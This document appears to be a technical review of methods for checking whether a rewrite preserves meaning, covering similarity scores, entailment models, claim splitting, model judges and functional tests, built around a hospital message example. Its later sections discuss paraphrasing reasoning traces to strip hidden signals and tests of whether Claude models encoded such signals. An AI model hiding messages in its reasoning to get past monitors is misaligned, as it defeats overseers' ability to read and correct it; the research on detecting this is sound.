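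Medical text contains many pairs of phrases that share most of their words but differ in meaning. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) used embeddings to compare phrases taken from medical reports, and chose a model adapted to medical terms because it matched their meaning best. Even so, the paper warns that "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" may be scored as highly similar.

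*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared how embedding models respond to harmless insertions and to negations, and found that some could tell the two apart while others could not. It adds that cosine similarity reduces the whole comparison to one number, so a change in a single spot may barely change that number.

Numbers are even harder for embedding models. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 1,000 questions about finance, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the answers might be that Alice owns a 20% stake or a 5% stake. A model got a question right if the correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's than the wrong answer's was. The models averaged 54%, while guessing would give 50%. They did best with numbers like 0.8, at 62%, and no better than chance with four-digit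 numbers. Models built from large language models averaged 56%, and older BERT-like models averaged 51%. Extra training on financial text didn't clearly help.

To pass this test, a model must represent that 20 is more than 15, whereas a drift check only needs the score to fall when 20 becomes 5. Deng and colleagues also left out dates and times, so they did not test mistakes like "6 am". In a more relevant experiment, they wrote 1,000 versions of a sentence about a shareholder, identical except for the size of the holding, and compared each version with the next. The cosines were bunched near 1, much closer together than when they embedded the numbers alone, because the rest of the sentence outweighed the number. Changing a dose in the middle of a long handover note would probably have little effect on the score for the same reason.

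### A safety check that approved everything

Developers already build these scores into automatic checks. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited one such check, which a working system used to test whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The check flagged any rewrite whose cosine fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, and it flagged none of them, because their cosines ranged from 0.83 to nearly 1. In one rewrite, an instruction about participants with chest pain changed from "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug", with a cosine of 0.96.

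Raising the cutoff would not have made the check reliable, because the 15 faithful rewrites in the audit scored between 0.87 and 0.99, in the middle of the range for the broken ones. Even with a cutoff chosen afterwards to fit the test data, the check's balanced accuracy was at most 0.58. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of broken rewrites the check catches and the share of faithful ones it passes, and guessing gives 0.5.

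The score did worse on changed quantities and units, and on "must" weakened to "should", than on negations, and these are errors that a hospital worries about. Frias measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random faithful rewrite scores higher than a random broken one. At 0.5 the score is useless, and at 0 it ranks every pair the wrong way round. AUROC was about 0.44 for negations in both of the audit's collections. It was 0.16 in one collection and 0.07 in the other for changed quantities and units, and 0 and 0.13 for "must" weakened to "should".

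These scores can mislead partly because reversing an instruction usually takes one or two words, while restating it faithfully replaces most of them. Frias showed how much this pattern affects a test by building four groups of examples: faithful and reversed, each with high and with low word overlap. Comparing only the high-overlap reversals with the low-overlap restatements made all nine embedding setups appear worse than chance, with an AUROC of exactly 0 in 13 of 18 comparisons. When Frias held word overlap equal, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. The two strongest setups distinguished complete reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90.

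So some embeddings carry information about negation, but differences in wording outweigh it. The same caution applies to Pauli and colleagues' test set, whose design resembles the lopsided comparison. Neither result makes a fixed cutoff reliable, however, because real messages aren't matched for wording. In Frias's data, the best cutoffs for heavily and lightly reworded texts differed by 0.11 to 0.56, but a deployed check uses one cutoff for both.

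Frias also tried to fix the check. With the embedding model that had done best in the balanced test, it still did no better than chance. A formula that combined the cosine with the amount of shared wording looked useful on one collection of rewrites, where its balanced accuracy was 0.75, but on another collection, written separately, its balanced accuracy was 0.53, which is close to chance.

The audit had only ten pairs per task in each of its four groups, used one person to assign the labels, and examined only one deployed system from end to end, so it can't establish how often such checks fail elsewhere. But the scores of good and bad rewrites overlapped completely, which is consistent with the result for Baral's legal edits, which barely changed seven similarity scores.

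### Where the scores are useful

A similarity score is a good measure of how heavily a system has rewritten a text. In Frias's balanced test, all nine embedding setups separated light rewording from heavy rewording almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.975. Word overlap also measures this, with less computation, and is easier to explain to the people who run the system.

BLEU is useful for checking a paraphrase defense, because a score near 1 between source and output means that the paraphraser has changed almost nothing. A low score is necessary for the defense to work but not sufficient, since a code could survive in the order of the ideas. The hospital can also use BLEU to monitor its rewriter. If the rewriter normally changes one word in ten and begins to change half of them after a software update, someone should read a sample, even though the score doesn't show whether the new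 rewrites are worse.

The scores also help detect obvious failures. Suppose the rewriter's model refuses to rewrite the nurse's message and returns "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." The two texts share only the word "that", so the F1 is 2/21, or about 0.10. An empty output scores 0, and another patient's message attached by mistake will usually score low too. An exact copy scores 1, so if the original is known to contain an insult, a score of 1 means the rewriter failed to remove it.

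When rewrites change much of the wording, embeddings are safer than word counts for flagging outputs with low similarity to the source. In one of Frias's collections, some faithful rewrites shared only 6% of their distinct words with the source. A cutoff based on shared words would have rejected them, but their embedding cosines stayed above 0.86. A team can choose a cutoff by scoring a few hundred outputs that people have accepted and setting it just below nearly all of their scores. Outputs under the cutoff go to a person or back to the rewriter, and the rest, including rewrite B, still need their claims checked.

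## Checking claims with entailment models, questions and model judges

Rewrite B gets high similarity scores because its twelve unchanged words outweigh the two changed ones. A claim check tests each statement separately, so a correct dose can't make up for a wrong time. Most claim checks come from research on summarization, where systems often add claims that aren't in the original article.

### Entailment models

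One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment model takes a premise and a hypothesis and gives the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. With the nurse's message as the premise, "A 40-unit dose almost killed him" should come out as entailed and "His kidneys are failing" as neither.

Early attempts to run these models on whole summaries reached 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced the failure to length, because the models had learned mostly from pairs of single sentences. In their example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document backed the last sentence. Their method works on smaller pieces:

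1. Split the source and the output into sentences.
2. Run the entailment model on every pair of a source sentence and an output sentence.
3. For each output sentence, keep the highest entailment probability.
4. Average these probabilities.

In the example, the three summary sentences scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. The 0.04 also shows which sentence is wrong. A variant that replaces the third step with a small trained layer reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% across six datasets, five percentage points above earlier methods.

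A safety team should look at the lowest probability among an output's sentences as well as the average. If nine sentences score 0.98 and an invented tenth scores 0.04, the average is still 0.89.

Comparing each output sentence with single source sentences fails when a claim draws on several parts of the source, so AlignScore (2023) uses longer passages. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, takes each output sentence's highest score against any chunk, and averages those scores. Its developers trained it on data from seven tasks, including paraphrasing and fact verification.

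*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a model trained to check every part of a sentence. In one of its examples, a summary says that experts reject the airlines' excuse that weather and labor problems are beyond their control. In the interview being summarized, the expert rejected the excuse about labor but accepted the one about weather, so the sentence is only partly wrong. To create training data with partial errors like this, the researchers had a language model split a claim into facts and write, for each fact, two sentences that supported it only when combined. The language model then wrote one document containing all these sentences and another that omitted one of them and so no longer supported the claim. A checker with 770 million parameters, trained partly on this data, matched GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost.

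Small entailment models remain in use. *Faithful by Design* (2026) applied one to 1,800 model-written summaries of clinical trials and measured the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5. But the study used each trial's whole record as the premise, and Laban and colleagues had found that entailment models fail on documents of 50 sentences or more.

### Questions and answers

Another family of measures, which includes QuestEval (2021) and QAFactEval (2022), checks whether the same questions get the same answers from both texts. Laban and colleagues describe the usual steps: a model generates questions from one text, a question-answering model answers each question from both texts, and a program compares the answers. For rewrite B, the question "Until when must he go without insulin?" gets the answer "6 am" from the output and "6 pm" from the source.

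The errors this method can find depend on which text the questions are generated from. Questions from the output reveal additions and alterations but miss omissions, such as the dose if the output has dropped it. Questions from the source reveal the missing dose but not an invented remark about the patient's kidneys. QuestEval generates questions from both texts.

The method depends on asking the right question, and on a comparison that treats "6 pm" and "18:00" as the same answer but "6 pm" and "6 am" as different ones. A comparison based on shared words would get both wrong. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists question answering among the earlier approaches to checking. Its own system keeps part of the idea by asking several models closed questions about each part of a claim.

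### Splitting a text into claims

FActScore, introduced in 2023 for checking biographies written by language models, splits a text into short facts and checks each one. This takes many calls to a model. According to *MiniCheck*, a biography of 110 to 150 words yields 26 to 41 facts, and comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. A safety transformation has only one source to compare against, so the same biography would need 26 to 41 checks.

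Claims make it possible to define support and coverage exactly:

support = (claims in the output that the source entails) / (all claims in the output)

coverage = (required claims in the source that the output entails) / (all required claims in the source)

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the nurse's message has two required claims: the ban on insulin lasts until 6 pm, and a dose of 40 units nearly killed the patient.

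| Output | Support | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite A | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Rewrite B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "Please wait until 6 pm to give him insulin again." | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| Rewrite A with "His kidneys are failing" added | 2/3 | 2/2 |

A claim about a limit should state exactly where the limit lies. If the first claim used the similar wording "Nobody may give him insulin before 6 pm", it would also follow from a longer ban. If rewrite B's "before 6 am" means the next morning, its ban includes every hour before 6 pm, and a strictly logical checker would count the claim as covered.

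### Running the check in both directions

Most faithfulness metrics measure only whether the source supports what the output says. SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck all start from the output's sentences, and *HalluScan* (2026) defines its faithfulness score as the share of the output's claims that a model judge considers supported. Such scores don't penalize omissions, and an omission can even raise them. In Laban and colleagues' example, deleting the unsupported sentence raises the summary's score from 0.67 to 0.985, as it should. But then deleting the correct sentence that scored 0.98 would raise the score again, to 0.99. A rewriter that reduced every message to "Please wait" could get a nearly perfect score.

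Swapping the texts fixes this problem. The output becomes the premise and each required claim becomes a hypothesis, so the same model that measured support now measures coverage. The team should use its list of required claims, not every statement in the source. Otherwise rewrite A would score 2/3 because it correctly removed the claim that the patient is an idiot.

Each claim also has to make sense on its own. "It nearly killed him" can't be checked without knowing what "it" and "him" refer to, so many systems first replace pronouns with names. This can introduce errors if the model picks the wrong name.

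The list of claims is another weak point. If the model that extracts claims from the source misses the dose, coverage will look perfect even when the output omits it too. A simple program can flag numbers, times and negations that appear in no claim, but such rules are better used to prompt a second look than to decide the result. In Hobbs and Hinson's test of their system, a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source correctly rejected 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

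The evidence on whether splitting improves accuracy is mixed. *MiniCheck* found it unnecessary for its own model. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared checks of single claims with checks of whole summaries on four datasets. Splitting raised the larger AlignScore model's average balanced accuracy from 58.3% to 65.2%, but GPT-4o did better on whole summaries (up to 77.4%) than on single claims (73.0%). GPT-4o's prompts also differed between the two settings, so splitting may not explain the whole gap. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) got better results by giving a language model one sentence at a time. Splitting probably matters little for a message as short as the nurse's and more for a long handover note with one wrong detail.

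### Writing a prompt for a model judge

A model judge can do all of this in one call: a language model reads both texts and reports what changed. The prompt has to name the licensed change, because otherwise the judge must guess whether a missing insult counts. For the hospital's rewriter, it might read:

> Compare the source message with the rewritten message. The rewriter may remove insults and swearing, and may turn an order into a polite request. It may change nothing else. Use only the two messages, not your own medical knowledge.
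>
> 1. List every difference in meaning and quote the words from both messages. Check the patient, drug, dose, unit, time, negations and degree of certainty.
> 2. Mark each difference as allowed or not allowed.
> 3. For each required claim below, answer yes or no: does the rewritten message still state it?
> 4. For each statement in the rewritten message, answer yes or no: does the source support it?

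For rewrite B, the list should contain the change from "idiot" to "man", which is allowed, and the change from "6 pm" to "6 am", which isn't.

Without the ban on outside knowledge, a judge may accept an addition that happens to be true. HalluScan's prompt has the judge use general knowledge as well as the source, which suits testing whether an answer is accurate but not whether a text has changed. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odorless is factually correct but contradicts the passage.

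Naming the same kinds of error in each judge's prompt also makes comparisons between judges fairer. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) compared two models and noticed before publication that only one model's prompt mentioned wrong names as a kind of error. They added this to the other prompt and repeated the runs.

A model judge should list the differences before giving its verdict. Language models write from left to right, so the judge can then base its verdict on the list. If it gives the verdict first, it tends to write a list that justifies it. A person can also check a list of quoted differences much faster than a "no" alone.

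There is less evidence that such reasoning makes the verdicts more accurate. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) had judges argue that a text met the standard, then that it didn't, before answering and stating their confidence. The prompt also warned them against overconfidence. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 8.9 to 3.8 percentage points. Newer models maintained their balanced accuracy under this prompt but did not clearly improve it, and older ones such as GPT-4o lost some. Do Rosario and Atef found that a higher reasoning setting improved OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by only 0.3 points, though their prompt told the model to keep its reasoning out of the answer.

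Labeled examples had a much larger effect. Tamber and colleagues showed a judge nine other summaries of the same article, with the errors that people had marked in them. On FaithBench, a set of difficult summaries, this raised the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini to 84.0%, from 68.8% with the best ordinary prompt. A live chat has no other rewrites of the same message, so a hospital would have to use labeled rewrites of similar messages, which would probably help less.

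### Scales and yes-or-no verdicts

Many studies ask a judge for a grade from 1 to 5. Hsiao notes that these grades tend to cluster on a few values, which makes outputs hard to rank. A team also has to decide what to do with an output graded 4, whereas a yes or no for each required claim leads directly to a decision.

Weak judges may also handle yes-or-no questions better than rating scales. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used both formats to ask models whether a rewritten English sentence had the requested sentiment. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the correlation with human ratings was 0.16 for the scale and 0.49 for yes or no. With GPT-4 the format made little difference, with correlations of 0.92 for the scale and 0.89 for yes or no. This comparison covers only style, because the study used only a scale to judge whether content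 was preserved.

A team can ask the judge for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each verdict and use it to decide which outputs people read first. The specification should define how severe each error is, because a judge can follow a reasonable scale and still reach a dangerous result, such as giving rewrite B a 4 for one small difference.

### Known faults of model judges

Judges miss small errors in long texts. Hobbs and Hinson checked a set of news summaries, each several sentences long and most entirely correct. A single model that read each summary as a whole caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. Their system, which also checks each part separately with up to three models, caught 33. The errors that only their system caught included swapped sides in an event and wrong times or quantities, the kind of mistake that rewrite B makes.

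Fluent writing can raise an overall grade. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, had people and five recent models rate summaries written by humans and by those same models. Both groups preferred the human summaries for faithfulness and informativeness, but the model summaries matched or beat them on coherence in several comparisons. A single grade mixes these qualities, so a drift check should measure content alone.

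Model judges may also favor their own writing. Liu and colleagues excluded each model's ratings of its own summaries for this reason, and found that including them reversed the ranking of human and model summaries in some cases. The hospital should therefore not use the model that wrote the rewrites as their only judge.

Some judges report too many errors and others too few. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found both tendencies, depending on the model, with short hotel descriptions. Scores can also change when the same judge rates the same text again, according to earlier studies reviewed in *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026). Running the judge several times on a few hundred messages shows how often its verdict changes, but doesn't reveal errors it makes every time.

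Error rates that look low for one sentence add up over a text. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several judges' verdicts with one person's labels for 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The verdicts of the best judge, Qwen3-32B, differed from the person's labels on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and those of the worst judge differed on up to 29%. At an error rate of 12% per sentence, a five-sentence output would have a 47% chance of at least one wrong verdict if the errors were independent.

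A judge can make the same mistakes as the rewriter, especially if both come from the same model family. If the rewriter misreads an abbreviation for a dose, a related judge may misread it the same way and approve the result. Adding judges does not reliably solve the problem of shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) added a different type of model to a panel of three language models that graded texts against rubrics. The larger panel beat the best single judge on three datasets, but by at most 2.0 points, and none of the gains was statistically clear.

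Do Rosario and Atef found more variation between models when they checked claims against a source. Their two models disagreed on 15.2% of claims, and each was right in roughly half of those cases. Adding a judge from another company is therefore worthwhile if the team sends disagreements to a person, since a majority vote would discard the verdict of the only judge that detected the wrong time.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

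The main public test is LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* introduced and its maintainers later extended. It now combines 11 datasets of claims from summaries, answers and Wikipedia articles. Each claim has a source document and a human label of supported or unsupported. A checker's score is its balanced accuracy averaged over the datasets. No item tests whether a text left something out, so a checker with a perfect score could still fail to detect omissions.

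Progress on this test has been slow. *HalluGuard* (October 2025) reported 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general language model. In November 2026, the six best published systems scored between 77.8% and 79.5%, and Hobbs and Hinson's own system reached 79.5% on all 29,320 claims. The top five were decision models, which choose an answer from a fixed list and give it a probability, without writing text. They have replaced the older entailment and question-based checkers at the top of the ranking.

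Scores differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Hobbs and Hinson's system scored about 90% on steps of reasoning and 60% on answers to experts' questions, where no leading system did much better. Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels, because people disagree about borderline cases. Agreement (alpha) among the experts who labeled FaithBench was 0.75 on clear cases but 0.58 when the categories included doubtful ones.

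Checkers with nearly the same score can also make different mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson compared their system with the three models it consults, on a sample of 2,992 claims:

| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General language model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
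| Combined system | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The hospital would want the general model's high catch rate, but the model also raises many false alarms. If 100 of every 10,000 claims were wrong, it would flag about 80 of them, along with some 2,000 correct claims. Short chat messages are probably easier to check than the benchmark's long documents, so the hospital needs to measure the catch rate and the false-alarm rate on its own messages.

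Do Rosario and Atef found the same pattern with newer models. They gave 495 LLM-AggreFact claims to GPT-6 Astra and to Jev, a decision model. Their balanced accuracies were 73.8% and 73.3%, too close to tell the models apart, but GPT-6 Astra wrongly accepted 14% of the unsupported claims, while Jev accepted 23%. GPT-6 Astra used no reasoning on most claims, so its result reflects performance with little reasoning rather than the best it can do.

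FaithBench is deliberately harder. Bao and colleagues collected 660 summaries by ten language models, mostly of passages where existing checkers disagreed, and had experts mark the errors. The best checker in 2024 reached a balanced accuracy of 58%. Tamber and colleagues reported 68.8% for an ordinary prompt, but they left out the doubtful cases, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Ludwick and Hsiao's judge, which uses Hsiao's debate prompt, had an AUROC of 0.707 in 2026, meaning it rated a random faithful summary above a random unfaithful one about 71% of the time. All these tests concentrate on difficult cases, so they underestimate how well a judge would do on ordinary outputs.

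### Judging rewrites in English, Hindi and Bengali

Summaries are not rewrites, and English is not every language. Mukherjee and colleagues tested judges on sentences that models had rewritten to reverse the sentiment, in English, Hindi and Bengali, or to remove toxic language, in English and Hindi. They correlated each measure with people's ratings of preserved content:

| Measure | Sentiment, English | Sentiment, Hindi | Sentiment, Bengali | Detoxification, English | Detoxification, Hindi |
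|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| BERTScore | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| BLEURT | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

GPT-4 clearly beat the similarity scores only on English detoxification. It looks better when judged by rank correlation, which compares only the order of the outputs. By that measure, it led the other methods in every column but the last, where it got 0.42, slightly below the best method's 0.45.

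These results are far below the 0.82 that Pauli and colleagues obtained with a prompted judge on their new test set, perhaps partly because Mukherjee and colleagues used ordinary system outputs, on which Pauli and colleagues' judge also did less well. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer judges may do better in all three languages. A team that works in Hindi or Bengali should still test its judge in that language, because the ranking of the scores varied by language.

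### Choosing a method

Using a strong judge to check every message was once too expensive. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* put the price of checking its examples at up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with small models. In 2026, Do Rosario and Atef paid $8.93 per thousand claims for GPT-6 Astra and about five cents for Jev. If the hospital's rewriter handles 350 messages, each with two required claims and two claims in the output, checking all 1,400 claims would cost about $12.50 with GPT-6 Astra and seven cents with Jev, or less because the messages are short.

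Using the cheap model first and sending doubtful claims to the expensive one cut the cost to $2.92 per thousand with no measurable loss of balanced accuracy. But sending randomly chosen claims worked equally well, and the combination accepted 19% of unsupported claims, compared with 14% for GPT-6 Astra. For messages about drugs and doses, the saving isn't worth the extra errors.

The table shows which changes each method can detect if its models answer correctly.

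| Method | Substitution ("6 am") | Deletion (dose missing) | Insertion (failing kidneys) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, output against source | Yes, but an average can hide it | No | Yes | Low: a small model, one run per sentence or pair of sentences |
| Entailment in both directions | Yes | Yes, for listed claims | Yes | Low: about twice as many runs, plus the list of required claims |
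| Questions from the output | If a question covers the detail | No | If a question covers it | Medium: writing each question, answering it twice and comparing |
| Questions from both texts | If a question covers the detail | If a question covers it | If a question covers it | Medium: about twice as many questions |
| Single claims, output against source | Yes | No | Yes | Medium to high: one call to split the text, then one per claim |
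| Single claims in both directions | Yes | Yes, for listed claims | Yes | Medium to high: about $0.05 to $9 per 1,000 checks, plus splitting |
| Model judge that lists differences | Yes, but often missed in long texts | Yes, if the prompt names the required claims | Yes | Medium: one longer call per message, plus time to read the flagged lists |

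## Comparing readers' decisions before and after a paraphrase

A functional test compares what readers do with two texts, whereas a claim check compares the texts themselves. Some readers get the source, others get the output, and both groups face the same decision or answer the same questions. If the groups respond differently, the transformation has probably changed something that matters to them. The test can also reveal a loss that nobody thought to put on a list of claims.

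Paraphrase defenses must change the wording enough to break any hidden signal, but readers of the new text should still reach the same decisions as readers of the original.

### The value of a text to its reader

Anwar and colleagues define the usable information in a text with a utility function u(Y, c), which gives the value of making decision c when the correct answer is Y. Let X be what the reader already knows and Z the text. The best average utility the reader can reach is:

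U(without text) = max over d of E[u(Y, d(X))]

U(with Z) = max over d of E[u(Y, d(X, Z))]

Here d is a way of turning information into a decision, E is the average over all cases, and the maximum covers every way of deciding that this kind of reader is capable of. The usable information in Z is the difference:

I(Z) = U(with Z) − U(without text)

Anwar and colleagues call this generalised V-information, where V is the set of ways the reader can decide. It measures how much the text improves the reader's decisions. By this measure, a French text is worth nothing to someone who reads only English, however much information it contains.

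The loss caused by a transformation is I(source) − I(output). The utility without any text cancels out, so the loss is U(with source) − U(with output). A team should still measure how readers do without the text, because that shows how much the source helped them.

Suppose the nurse's colleagues must decide at noon, 3 pm, 7 pm and 10 pm whether they may give the patient insulin. The right answers are no, no, yes and yes. A right answer scores 1, a needless wait scores 0 and a premature dose scores −10.

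| What the colleague reads | Right answers | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and always waits | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Source | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Rewrite A | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Rewrite B, understood as 6 am tomorrow | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Rewrite B, understood as 6 am today | 2 of 4 | −4.5 |

Both readings of rewrite B give the same accuracy, and only the utility reflects that one delays two doses while the other could kill the patient.

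The last row also shows how a real test differs from the formula. The formula assumes that readers make the best possible use of the text, which can mean ignoring it, so the text's value never falls below zero. But a colleague who trusts rewrite B can do far worse than one who has no message. The formula also understates the harm from consistent errors, because a reader who had learned that the rewriter always turns pm into am could reverse the mistake and lose nothing. The test readers should therefore resemble the real ones and have no practice with the rewriter's outputs.

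### Setting up a fair comparison

People can't forget a source they have read, so a test with people needs two randomly assigned groups, one for each version. A model can read both versions in separate sessions. Everything except the text should stay the same. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, the paraphrase replaces a model's reasoning trace and leaves the surrounding instructions unchanged.

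When the same model answers the same n questions using the original and then the paraphrase, the analyst should count the changes in each direction. If b answers go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, accuracy changes by (c − b)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. With 1,000 questions, 40 new errors and 20 new successes, accuracy falls by 2 percentage points. The standard error is 0.8 points, so the true loss probably lies between 0.5 and 3.5 points.

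In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), two model judges had to find the step where a recorded attempt at a task went wrong. Another model then reworded the reasoning at that step in 285 records. GPT-4.1 found 174 of the faulty steps before the rewording and 178 after it, and Claude Sonnet 5 found 167 and 168. The paper found no sign that the judges depend on exact wording, but the test was small, and the 95% interval for GPT-4.1's change runs from a loss of 2.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.9. The effect also depended on the reader, since a text classifier that identified all 285 steps from the original wording identified only 273 after the rewording.

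### Loan decisions based on paraphrased summaries

Anwar and colleagues tested two paraphrasers on summaries of invented loan applications. A model read only the summary of each application and decided whether to accept or reject the applicant. The light paraphraser had instructions to keep the structure and every detail. The aggressive one had to keep all the meaning but choose its own vocabulary, sentence breaks and layout.

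A model first compared 600 summaries with each paraphraser's versions, checking for changes to figures or employment details, and for additions or omissions. It rated the content as preserved in 97% of the light paraphraser's pairs and 84% of the aggressive one's.

The functional test used 2,000 summaries that contained no hidden signal, so the paraphrasers had nothing to remove. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

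| Version the reader saw | All applications | Those it should accept | Those it should reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Light paraphrase | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Aggressive paraphrase | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The small overall fall, from 0.69 to 0.66, combines a large loss on rejections with a small gain on acceptances. Of every 1,000 applicants the reader should have turned down, it approved 330 before the aggressive paraphrase and 410 after it. If half of all applicants should be turned down, and a wrong approval costs a bank five times as much as a wrong refusal, the paraphrase raises the number of errors by 8% and their total cost by 19%.

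The overall figure also understates the damage because the answer key is unreliable. In 30% of cases, the answer that counts as correct is the opposite of what the applicant's finances suggest, so even a perfect reader of the finances would score only about 0.70. If a reader judges the finances correctly in a share a of cases, and its mistakes are unrelated to the reversed answers, its measured accuracy is:

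0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a

A 3-point fall in measured accuracy therefore corresponds to a 7.5-point fall in how often the reader judges finances correctly. The reversed answers may also explain the apparent gain on acceptances, since a reader that wrongly approves a weak applicant is sometimes marked correct.

The aggressive paraphraser made mistakes that a bank would notice. It turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones, which multiplies them by twelve, and changed "12 years" of self-employment to "a decade and a half" and "full-time" work to a "permanent position". One summary put an applicant's expenses at $71,190 and income at $50,671, but the paraphrase mentioned a deficit without giving either figure. Anwar and colleagues think such vagueness explains the extra approvals, because high expenses and negative cash flow are the main grounds for rejection.

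Unfamiliar style may also partly explain the fall on rejections. The decision model had learned from short, bulleted summaries. When Anwar and colleagues gave it long, analytical ones, it tended to accept applicants regardless of their finances. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when it first restated each summary in its own style. The aggressive paraphrases may have caused some of the same bias toward accepting applicants, in which case lost content doesn't explain the whole fall.

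The 84% figure is also rough. One base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, both wrote the paraphrases and judged them, so it could have missed its own mistakes. It was also sometimes too strict. It marked one paraphrase as degraded when the main change was that amounts were written in words instead of digits. Damage from the aggressive paraphraser was also greater in the functional test, which doesn't depend on the judge's verdicts.

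### How much rewriting a text can bear

Between 27% and 54% of the word pairs, which ROUGE counts, were new in the light paraphrases, compared with 68% to 84% in the aggressive ones. Anwar and colleagues conclude that content was lost because the rewriting was so heavy. The comparison between the two paraphrasers supports this, but the pattern is much weaker across the aggressive paraphraser's six sets of summaries. In one set, 83% of the word pairs were new and the judge found 86% of the paraphrases faithful. In another, 68% of the pairs were new and the judge found 81% of the paraphrases faithful. The instructions and the type of text probably matter as well as the amount of rewriting.

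A team can look for a better compromise by trying several sets of rewriting instructions on the same texts. For each set, it should record how much the wording changes and how often readers make each kind of wrong decision. It should then choose the set that changes the wording most while keeping dangerous errors within the specification's limit.

Very strong paraphrasing may also require changes that would be errors in other texts. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) considers a paraphraser that may replace a 20-digit number in a reasoning trace with a random one if nothing else in the context explains it. This would destroy any message hidden in the digits. In a hospital note, the same rule could replace a patient's record number, which the surrounding text also doesn't explain, and so attach the note to the wrong person.

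### Training models on paraphrased reasoning

In 2025, Anthropic used a functional test to find out whether an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on hidden signals in the wording of its reasoning:

1. The researchers collected 10,000 traces in which the model had solved a math problem correctly.
2. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased them.
3. The researchers trained one copy of the base model (the model before it learned to reason at length) on the original traces and another on the paraphrases.
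4. Both copies solved problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems.

The two copies differed in accuracy by only one or two percentage points. The test could have revealed a loss, because the task depended on the reasoning. Copies that learned to answer with an empty trace, or after counting from 1 to 3,000, did poorly, and a real trace raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

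A paraphrase can be unfaithful even when accuracy is nearly equal. In one published example, the original trace correctly works out that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then continues, "Actually, hang on." The paraphrase replaces this with "This is wrong," which turns a pause to check into a false report of an error. The paraphraser's instructions had recommended that sentence for places where the model changes course. Such a change may not affect the final answer, but it would mislead a monitor looking for models that knowingly give wrong answers.

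Another version of the test paraphrases each paragraph while the model is still reasoning, so the model continues from the new wording. In an exploratory trial, Anthropic asked the model to put its thoughts into separate marked blocks, as this version requires, but didn't paraphrase anything. Accuracy on MATH fell by 7 points. Without that control, the researchers could have blamed the paraphrasing for a loss caused by the format. Any functional test needs a similar control, in which the text goes through every step except the change of wording.

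Anthropic has since used the training test on newer models. Anwar and colleagues describe its use on Claude Opus 4.6. Sheffield and colleagues report that original and paraphrased traces from Claude Mythos Preview led to similar performance.

### Two readings of either result

Anwar and colleagues object that either result of the training test is ambiguous. If the copy trained on paraphrases does as well as the other, the traces may have contained no hidden signal, or both copies may have learned a signal that survived paraphrasing. If it does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a useful signal or damaged the content.

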